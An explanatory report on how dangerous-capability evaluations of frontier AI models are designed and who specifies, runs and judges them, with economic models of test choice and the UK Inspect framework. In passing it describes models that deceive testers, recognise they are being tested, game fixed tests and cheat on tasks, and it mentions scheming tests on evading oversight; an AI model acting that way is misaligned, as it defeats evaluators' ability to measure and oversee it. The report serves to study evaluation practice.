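# Who specifies dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier AI models

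## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what does it mean to specify one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. These tests mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Companies and governments rely partly on the results to decide whether a model is released and with what safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

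Providers usually group biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. The fear is that a model would give an untrained person a specialist's know-how. In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model would find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, alone or on an attacker's behalf. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Evaluators therefore look for abilities that could lead to it, such as doing AI research without human help or deceiving the people who run the tests. Manipulation means changing what people believe or do without their full awareness. According to Bengio and colleagues, most providers' published safety policies cover CBRN, cyber and autonomy, but fewer cover manipulation.

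Several parties take part in this work. Providers are the companies that develop models and put them on the market. Testing institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. It also has a mandate to evaluate the models itself, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) notes. External evaluators are organisations independent of the provider, though many work under contract to the companies whose models they test.

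### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the quickest evaluations to run, taking days at most when automated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies, gives two examples: a benchmark of questions on knowledge that could interest weapon-makers, and a set of virology troubleshooting problems on which evaluators compare a model's scores with those of medical professionals. But knowing an answer is only indirectly connected to causing harm.

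Agent tasks test more directly what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and the model works through many steps by itself. In cybersecurity the usual format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a larger target, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

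In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model they are testing. This can uncover dangers that a fixed list of tasks would miss. But the findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they run, and Bengio and colleagues report doubts about whether the results are reproducible.

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. One group of novices attempts the task with the model, another attempts it with ordinary resources such as the internet, and the difference between their results is the uplift. These studies are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. They can also understate or overstate the risk. A small sample may hide a real effect, and the organisers supply a laboratory and a clear goal, which removes obstacles that a real attacker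 would face.

Providers tend to start with the tests that take the least effort and continue only if necessary. If a new model scores below an older one that the provider already considers safe, testing may end there. If not, the provider looks for a "bottleneck", a skill whose absence experts believe keeps an attacker from causing severe harm, and tests whether the model supplies it. Providers simulate a whole attack last. Designing an evaluation therefore includes deciding when to stop testing.

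### The decisions in a specification

Specifying an evaluation means deciding its content. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks any capability test into elements that include the task, which system is tested, the conditions under which it runs, the metric and the baseline. For dangerous capabilities, the threat the evaluation starts from and the consequence it ends with also matter a great deal.

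The evaluator starts with a risk and a threat scenario that describes who would do the harm, what skills and money they would have, and where the model would help. For example, testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is different from testing whether it can help someone steal one. The evaluator then chooses tasks based on the scenario. These tasks are always stand-ins for the real danger, because evaluators can't let a model cause actual harm to test it. Badly chosen tasks give misleading results. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails to come up with new biological threats but could still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

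The specification also has to identify the model version, because providers keep changing a model before and after release, and the changes can be large. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower". A later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The evaluator must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of models on security tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on a set of hard capture-the-flag challenges because its safeguards led it to refuse every one before trying, so the score doesn't measure what the model could do without them.

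Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or extra training. Computing time is the easiest of these to measure. It is counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's ranges, each tenfold increase in the budget adds a roughly similar amount of progress, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau. A model may therefore score low only because the evaluator stopped early.

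More effort does not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. On one software-engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 percentage points, but on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On a benchmark of expert questions, repeated answering raised success by 25 points when the model was told after each attempt whether it was right, and by 9 points when it was not.

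There are also honest reasons to limit elicitation. For example, a test that tracks progress over time needs a different token budget from one that finds a model's limit. AISI caps one of its cyber suites at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models across years, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often that the suite no longer measures progress.

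Evaluators interpret a model's score by comparing it with a human baseline. In the same suite, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. How impressive the model looks depends on how expert the people in the baseline are, how long they get and whether they may use the internet.

The scoring method can change an evaluation's result even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all 10. An evaluator who counts only complete attacks would report 30%, while one who gives credit for each step would report 69%.

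The threshold is the result at which a model counts as dangerous enough to require safeguards or to block release. Setting it requires judging what a test score implies about real-world danger, which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the hardest parts of the work. In biology, some providers use expert performance as the threshold. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, they conclude that lack of expertise remains a barrier to harm. This assumes that people well below expert level could not do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues observe that providers' policies generally lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power.

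Last, the specification includes a rule for what happens when a model crosses the threshold, known in the field as an if-then commitment. Companies can attach different rules to the same label. In the policies that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, a "High" rating at OpenAI calls for safeguards and security controls, while a "High" rating at Meta means that the company does not release the model.

### Specifying, running and judging

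Specifying a test, running it, and judging what the result means are three separate jobs, and a phrase such as "the model passed independent testing" can obscure who did each. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of who should develop an evaluation from who conducts it, but warns that the distinction is not always clear. Drawing out a model's abilities often takes trial and error on that particular model, so the designer may need the same access as the tester. The paper also points out that a person who interprets a result may need to know in detail how the designer built the test.

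Judging involves a technical assessment of what the evidence shows about the model's ability and a decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some providers give these tasks to different people so that the technical staff do not work directly under the pressure of a product launch. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* makes a similar distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence, because the two probably take quite different skills.

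One party can fill all the roles, or several can share them. The British and American institutes shared them in July 2026, when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes that work. The last row of the table, a common suite, is hypothetical. It would be a fixed set of evaluations that every provider's model would have to take.

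| Arrangement | Specifies | Runs | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's in-house test | Provider | Provider's assessment team | Provider's decision-makers |
| AISI's test of Mythos Preview | AISI | AISI | AISI on ability, Anthropic on release |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | AISI and CAISI | AISI and CAISI on ability |
| EU Code of Practice | Provider | Provider or external evaluator | Provider, under the AI Office's supervision |
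| Common suite (hypothetical) | Public body | External evaluator | Regulator |

Even when an outside evaluator is named on a test, the model's provider may still be the one who judges the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents its cyber results under the name of Irregular, an external evaluator, but the provider itself judged the model's offensive ability to be "competent but clearly bounded". People may also disagree about how dangerous a model is even when models score similarly. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to accompany it with an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines this dispute.

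### One model, two cyber tests

Suppose two evaluators test the same model for offensive cyber ability. Both use the same threshold and count the model as dangerous if it takes over a company network in at least half of the trials, but they choose everything else separately. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Decision | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the target | Network with active defenders | Small network without active defenders |
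| Tools | Command line only | Command line and standard hacking tools |
| Time and computing budget per attempt | 2 hours, 10 million tokens | 2 days, 100 million tokens |
| Attempts per trial | One | Four, of which one must succeed |
| Success per attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Success per trial | 2% | 76% |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

Both sets of choices are defensible. Evaluator A reasons that companies watch their networks, that a failed break-in alerts the defenders, and that most criminals have little to spend. Evaluator B is considering a well-funded group that looks for weakly protected victims and moves on when an attack fails. The two have tested for different attackers, and a reader who sees only the score in a headline can't tell which attacker it applies to.

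Changing only the number of attempts would reverse B's conclusion. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the chance of at least one success is about 76%. With a single attempt, B would have reported 30% and placed the model below the threshold.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so the formula tends to overestimate success over repeated attempts. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a benchmark for reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber solved 17.2% of the tasks in one category with a single attempt and 43.8% with four. The formula would have predicted 53%, but the extra attempts still raised the score by a factor of about two and a half.

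The spending cap also affects a model's score. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of a set of security challenges under a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% under a cap of $2.10. The model would have been below a threshold of 80% at the lower cap and above it at the higher one.

The difficulty of the target can matter more than either. The Last Ones contains weaknesses that AISI planted and has no active defenders, and AISI drew conclusions from it only about small, weakly defended networks. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. An evaluator who used Zero Energy alone would have scored Sol at zero, although the earlier GPT-5.5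 had taken over the network in The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

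## Why does it matter who chooses the test?

Evaluators A and B hid nothing and still reached opposite conclusions about the same model. A provider has a similar range of defensible choices, and if it wants its model approved, it has a reason to prefer those that lead to a pass. Economists studying courts, drug approval and banking have found that a party can sway a decision by choosing the test, even if it reports the result truthfully and the decision-maker knows its motives.

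### How a truthful test can sway a decision

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

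Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and also in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even though she knows that only 30% of all defendants are guilty.

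The judge reasons correctly. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, requires only that her beliefs after the investigation average to her belief before it. Her probability of guilt ends up at 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, which averages to her original 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5). The prosecutor loses nothing when the evidence clears someone, because the judge would have acquitted that person anyway.

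### The provider's best test

The same reasoning applies to a regulator who decides whether a provider may release an AI model. Let p be the probability, before any test, that the model is dangerous, and t the highest risk the regulator accepts after a pass. Suppose, for illustration only, that p = 0.3 and t = 0.1. Without a test, the regulator rejects every model, because 30% is above its limit. With a perfect test, it would approve the 70% that are safe.

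The provider can get more than 70% approved. Its best test passes every safe model and passes dangerous ones with some probability q, which the provider makes as high as the regulator will tolerate. By Bayes' rule, the risk that remains after a pass is pq / (pq + 1 − p). Setting this equal to t and solving for q gives:

q = t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.26

The test detects about 74% of dangerous models. Approvals rise from 70% to 78%, and one in ten approved models is dangerous.

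With this test, the regulator does no better than if it rejected every model. Its 10% limit implies that it considers one dangerous approval as bad as nine safe approvals are good. Out of 1,000 models, it approves 700 safe ones and about 78 dangerous ones, so the harm (nine times 78, or roughly 700) cancels the benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical, because the test that is best for its designer gives the other side just enough evidence to agree.

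*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that the prosecutor gains from committing to an investigation only because the best investigation involves chance. A provider can get a similar effect from weak elicitation, without passing dangerous models at random. If it stops each test at a small token budget, it will find the danger in some models and miss it in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly describe choosing a test as choosing how much to "garble" information that is potentially available.

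### If the regulator fixes the test

Now suppose the regulator writes the test itself. The test passes every safe model and detects 95% of dangerous ones. Of 300 dangerous models, 15 get through, and they make up about 2% of approvals.

Once providers learn the test, they may train their models on similar tasks or adjust safeguards to the questions they expect, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. If this lowers detection to 60%, 120 dangerous models pass and make up about 15% of approvals. The fixed test becomes worse than the provider's own test once detection drops below 1 − q, or about 74%.

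| Test (1,000 models, 300 of them dangerous) | Detection | Models approved | Dangerous models approved | Dangerous share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's best test | 74% | 778 | 78 | 10% |
| Regulator's test when new | 95% | 715 | 15 | 2% |
| Regulator's test once providers know it | 60% | 820 | 120 | 15% |

The last row assumes that the regulator hasn't noticed the decline. If it had, it would see that 15% is above its limit and would stop approving models just because they passed. That would keep out the 120 dangerous models but also the 700 safe ones. A regulator that sets a fixed test therefore has to keep measuring how well the test works. The table also assumes that no safe model fails, but a real test would reject some.

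### When the assumptions fail

The provider's result depends on three assumptions: the provider commits to a test that the regulator can see, it reports the full result, and both sides know p.

If nothing binds the provider to the test it announces, it could announce a demanding test and secretly run a weaker one. It would gain most from a test that every model passes. A regulator who trusted the announcement would then approve all the models, including the 30% that are dangerous, while one who suspected the switch would ignore the results and approve none. Honest providers therefore have some interest in letting outsiders check how they test.

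The provider does not have to fix the whole design in advance, though, if its results are public. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that gathers evidence gradually and publishes it as it arrives. When the company has only one chance to apply, it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the regulator. As the costs of research and delay approach zero, the outcome approaches the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, so choosing when to stop testing can benefit the company as much as designing the test.

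Commitment is hardest to verify in elicitation, because a regulator can read the list of tasks but may not know how hard the testers tried. If the regulator believes that a test detects 95% of dangerous models, but weak elicitation has reduced this to 60%, it will approve the same 120 dangerous models as in the last row of the table. Limits on an outside investigation can have a similar effect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an inquiry into a breach involving OpenAI that covered only seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

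Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others. Withholding gains a provider nothing if the regulator knows which test it ran and can verify any result it shows, because the regulator will treat silence as bad news. But it can help the provider if the regulator doesn't know how many tests were run. Suppose a provider secretly runs a test with 95% detection six times on each model and reports a pass if any run produced one. A dangerous model is then caught only if it fails all six runs, which has probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%, if the runs are independent. That detection rate is slightly worse than that of the provider's own best test, even though every result it reported was true. Real runs are not fully independent, so the provider would usually need more than six to lower detection this far.

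A provider can also claim that a test produced no usable result. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studies applicants who can hide a bad result this way because tests sometimes do fail. When such failures are common, the applicant chooses a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above a threshold. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, likewise find that pass/fail certificates tend to dominate when sellers choose both the test and what to disclose. They also find that a public authority could improve the information by raising the standard for a certificate.

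Hidden testing doesn't always hurt the decision-maker. In the model from *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2021), the applicant benefits from hidden testing only if the decision-maker is already sufficiently inclined to approve, and in some cases both sides do better. But the model assumes that the applicant and decision-maker would agree if they knew the truth, which doesn't hold for a provider that wants approval regardless of the truth.

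*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants in the role of researcher could use private information to choose a favourable sample. They did this largely as theory predicted. The participants who evaluated their results departed significantly from the theory, so it may be unsafe to rely on regulators to discount selected evidence correctly.

Medicine deals with the problem through registration. Major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling anyone, so others can see when a trial's results go unreported. The EU's Code of Practice instead sets a duty to report all relevant results.

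The last assumption, that both sides know p, is doubtful for a new kind of model. Uncertainty about p can help the regulator. If the provider fears that the regulator puts the risk at 50% rather than 30%, it must lower q from 0.26 to 0.11 to be sure of approval, so its test must detect 89% of dangerous models. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) analyses a sender in this position, who sees only the receiver's past decisions and designs the test for the worst case consistent with them. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) finds that a little uncertainty also leads the sender to provide more information than in the basic model when the receiver must learn from limited samples.

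Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the regulator believes that 20% of models are dangerous when the true figure is 30%, the provider can raise q to 0.44, and 16% of approved models will be dangerous. If the regulator puts the risk at 10% or less, it will approve without any test.

### How applicants respond to a fixed test

Under a fixed test, how far detection falls depends on how much it costs to make a dangerous model look safe. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for a regulator when applicants can secretly alter the test's inputs. Its main example is the defeat device, software that lowers a car's emissions only during testing. In the paper's model, larger alterations cost the applicant more.

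The regulator does best by setting the pass mark above the standard it cares about. Applicants who meet the standard but miss the pass mark will then cheat to reach it, which does no harm because the regulator wants to approve them. Applicants below the standard would have to cheat more, and if cheating is hard enough they give up, so the regulator makes no mistakes.

When cheating is easier, the regulator has to deliberately pass some bad applicants, because applicants with a fair chance of passing honestly have less reason to cheat. When cheating takes no effort, the test gives the regulator no useful information unless the regulator can detect cheating, so detection matters most where cheating is easy. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) adds that when testers cannot commit to their future decisions, the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively they can test.

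A rule can also fail because of how it combines several requirements. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator can deter every non-compliant AI provider and still keep every compliant one in the market only if any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Rules that combine requirements as a checklist often violate this condition.

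Suppose a model must score below 50% on both a biology test and a cyber test. One model scores 70% and 10%, another 10% and 70%, and both fail. A service that sends each query to one of them at random averages 40% on each test and passes. The regulator could prevent this by banning that combination of scores, but it would then also reject a single model that scored 40% on both. Singh and colleagues ran their experiments on fairness and on misleading patterns in data, so applying their theorem to dangerous capabilities extends it.

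The cost of testing is a reason to leave more of the choice to providers. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is free and nobody minds waiting, companies in control get too many harmful products approved, while a regulator that commits to a standard in advance gets full information and makes no errors. When research costs money and delay matters, this ranking largely reverses, because the regulator asks for evidence that the company pays for, and the company abandons some good products too early. For AI, this matters most for expensive tests such as uplift studies. But Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare as the sum of the company's and the regulator's payoffs, so harm to the public counts only to the extent that the regulator considers it.

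A regulator and an applicant can share the choice of test. In *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests*, the regulator lists the tests it will accept and the applicant picks one. The regulator can then consider both the result and what it can infer from the applicant's choice. The paper gives the example of drug approval, where regulators let pharmaceutical companies design their own clinical studies.

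### Banks that used their own risk models

Banking rules offer evidence on what happens when companies design the measure used to regulate them. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Before 2007, the required amount depended on broad categories of loans. The Basel II rules then let banks calculate this amount with their own models of how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

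Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined the change in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach. These large banks accounted for about half of the loans. They moved their loan portfolios to the new rules in stages, over up to five years, so for a time a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others.

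This made it possible to compare estimates for companies that borrowed from two such banks, one of which had already moved the loan to the new rules while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

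Compared with actual defaults, the estimates that determined capital were too low, while the others had no such bias. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates. The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the low estimates, which suggests they knew about the risk. The bias was larger at banks that were short of capital and under a version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

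Behn and colleagues do not attribute this to fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. The underestimates were worst for loans issued after the reform, and the researchers conclude that the new incentives affected how well the models performed. They acknowledge other possible explanations, and they don't weigh the drawbacks against benefits such as increased lending. The supervisors had examined every model but had not prevented the bias. An AI regulator that reviews a provider's methods could have the same difficulty, and it would have far fewer outcomes to check them against than a bank supervisor, who can look at loan defaults.

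### Cars built for a fixed official test

European car makers worked under the opposite arrangement, in which officials set the test. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a set driving pattern, which made the results reproducible and comparable between manufacturers. In 2009 the EU introduced binding limits on carbon dioxide, with penalties, and used this test, last amended in the 1990s, to measure compliance.

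Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with fuel use on the road for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The data came from 15 sources, including drivers' fuel logs, company fleets and magazine tests. Real emissions rose from about 8% above the official figure in 2001 to 39% above it in 2017.

Official average emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre over the same period, a drop of 30%. Adding the gap to those averages gives a fall from about 184 to 165 grams, or only 10%. The standard coincided with some real improvement, but most of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

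This is weaker evidence of cause than the bank study, because there was no comparable group of cars outside the test. The gap was already growing before 2009, but it grew faster after 2007 and jumped when manufacturers redesigned their models, as one would expect if they were designing for the test. Drivers who record their fuel use may be unusual, but Tietge and colleagues argue that any such bias would be constant over time and would not affect the trend. The size of the gap and the banks' 22 to 29% measure different things, so comparing them can't show which arrangement is worse.

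The EU began to replace the test in 2017, and the new test restored much of the lost accuracy. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap in drivers' own records fell from a peak of about 37% for cars registered in 2016 to 11–12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023 under the new test. Fuel meters built into about 8 million cars show a larger gap for cars with combustion engines, which rose from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023.

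The new test also understates emissions from plug-in hybrids. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value on the road, mainly because the test greatly overestimates how much people drive them on electric power.

New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since 2021. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Commission must monitor the readings to ensure that the official fuel-consumption values remain representative. A regulator of AI models would find this kind of check much harder, because the real-world data would include the attacks that the tests are meant to prevent.

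## What does the UK's Inspect software settle, and what does it leave open?

Inspect is a free software library for building and running AI model evaluations. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, released it as open source on 10 May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the release would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), published on a European Commission website, also presented Inspect as a way to standardise testing and suggested that tools like it could help companies comply with the EU AI Act.

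If Inspect made testing consistent, evaluators who used it would no longer reach opposite conclusions just because they had set up their tests differently. Whether it can do this depends on how much of a test's specification the software fixes for its users.

### How an Inspect evaluation works

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset is a list of samples, each with an input, such as a question, and usually a target, such as the correct answer. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. It can be a single call to the model, or it can be an agent, which is a program that lets the model use tools over many turns. The scorer grades the answers.

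UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a simple capture-the-flag test in less than a page of code. Inspect reads the challenges from the dataset and copies the files for each one into a sandbox, which is isolated to keep the model from doing harm. It then sends the model a short prompt stating that it is playing capture the flag and describing what a flag looks like. The model submits a command or a piece of Python code, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step.

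This continues until the model submits an answer. If the answer is wrong, the model can try again, up to three submissions in all. Inspect also stops the run when the conversation reaches 30 messages. The scorer then passes the model if the flag appears anywhere in its submitted answer, and gives no partial credit.

Inspect writes a log of every evaluation, including the settings, the score on each sample and a transcript of what the model did. Anyone who has the log can read it in a web browser. A companion program can use another model to flag transcripts in which the tested model refused the task or seemed to detect that it was being tested. This check would distinguish a model that can't solve a challenge from one that refuses to try, as Claude Fable 5 did.

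Sandboxes need particular care in tests of dangerous capabilities, because the model may be good at breaking into computers. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes how Inspect keeps the model outside the sandbox and runs only the model's commands inside it. The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker containers are the easiest to start with, Kubernetes can simulate more complex environments, and Proxmox provides full virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation and suit high-risk tests.

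An accompanying protocol helps users decide how much isolation they need. It covers which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network. UK AISI expects senior staff and technical leads to make this decision case by case. Their choice can affect the score as well as the safety of the test, since a model without internet access can't look up a published attack.

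### What the user still decides

Inspect supplies a format and working parts for nearly every element of an evaluation, but the user chooses what goes into them.

| Element | What Inspect supplies | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A format for samples | Which risk to test, with which tasks |
| Model | Connections to more than 20 providers' services | Which version, and with which safeguards if there is a choice |
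| Agent and prompt | A ready-made agent | The wording of the prompt, and whether to use another agent |
| Tools | Standard tools, such as a command line and web search | Which of them the model gets |
| Attempts and limits | Counters that stop a run | The number of attempts and the caps on messages, tokens, time and cost |
| Sandbox | Several types of isolated environment | What is in it, and how isolated it is |
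| Scoring | Ready-made scorers | Which scorer to use, and whether to give partial credit |
| Record | A log of each evaluation | Who gets to see it |
| Threshold | Nothing | What score counts as dangerous |

AISI's examples vary in these settings. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the full guide to the software, opens with another capture-the-flag test. It also allows three submissions, but the model gets a to-do list instead of the Python tool, and there is no cap on messages. The tutorial's 30-message cap allows about 14 commands if the model runs them one at a time. A model that needs 20 commands would fail there but could pass under the guide's settings. Both examples are only meant to teach the software, but anyone who copied one for a real test would also copy its limits.

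The number of attempts can mean different things too. In the tutorial's test, getting another try implies that the last answer was wrong, and the model keeps the information it has gathered so far. Another evaluator might start the model afresh for each of three attempts, without feedback. Both could report success "within three attempts". In McFadyen and colleagues' test on expert questions, models gained far more from repeated answering when they got feedback.

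Grading can vary even when the tasks are identical. Some answers are too open-ended for a program to match against a target, so Inspect lets a model grade them. By default, the model being tested grades its own answers. Two models tested this way have different graders, so the gap between their scores may partly reflect how strictly each one grades. The user can prevent this by choosing one grader for all models.

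UK AISI intends this flexibility, and advises users to design tasks that work with any solver so that they can try different strategies. This helps with elicitation, because an evaluator can replace a weak agent with a better one without rewriting the test. But because the solver can vary, a task's name alone does not identify the test that somebody ran.

### The ready-made tests

Inspect users do not have to write their own tasks. In November 2024 AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run in Inspect. It lets a user run a benchmark against any model with a single command. Before the launch, separate organisations had often written their own versions of the same benchmark. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, described the lack of shared standards of measurement as one of the field's difficulties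 and the collection as an initial step towards addressing it.

UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests ready to run in Inspect, had 222 entries in June 2026. Of these, 129 came from Inspect Evals and 93 from Inspect Harbor, a separate package that runs tests written for another framework.

Most of the tests in the catalogue measure general ability. Coding is the largest category, with 72 entries, and there are tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension, law and the computer game RuneScape. The catalogue lists 14 tests under cybersecurity and 6 under scheming, which covers abilities such as evading oversight. With the tests of hazardous knowledge, laboratory biology and manipulation from other categories, about 25 entries bear on dangerous capabilities, or one in nine. Benchmarks of AI research, such as PaperBench, would add a few more. This count is generous, because some of the cybersecurity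 entries are multiple-choice quizzes or tests of defensive work. Another 21 entries come under "safeguards", but most of those test how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, rather than what it can do.

Biological and chemical weapons get little coverage. The most direct test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None of the entries is an uplift study, which needs human participants and can't run as a software package.

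The maintainers' selection criteria help explain the mix. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) lists some of them: a test should be well cited, come from a major company or academic group, be hard for frontier models and allow comparison with existing results. These criteria are sensible for a research library, but they favour benchmarks that are already popular, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation should start from a threat. Anyone can also download the tests, including a provider training a model, while testing institutes keep some of their own tests private.

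The catalogue sometimes lists different tests under the same name. It has two versions of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 software-engineering tasks. One version hides the project's history from the model and blocks access to the code-sharing site GitHub, where the model might find the solution. The catalogue lists no such protection for the other. It also has two versions of StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, one with 324 samples and the other with 150.

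Even a careful conversion can change a score. RExBench tests whether an agent can extend published AI research. When its developers ran the same agent and model on the original and the Harbor version, the success rate on one task was 67% in the original and 100% in the Harbor version. They did only three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Keeping the tests reliable

Users have also complained that the tests do not always work properly. Arcadia Impact, which maintained Inspect Evals at the time, interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers in June 2025, then collected feedback from six people at AISI and two at CAISI that September. Some users did not trust the implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. They reported failures that produced no error message, such as badly configured tools or models that had found a way to cheat. Updates to software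 that a test relied on could also change how the test worked without anyone noticing.

Arcadia Impact described these problems in a request for funding, so it had a reason to emphasise them, but its explanation is plausible. Researchers usually write a benchmark for a paper and have little incentive to maintain it. Others then use it for more serious purposes, such as testing a model before release. Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and received funding for 1.2.

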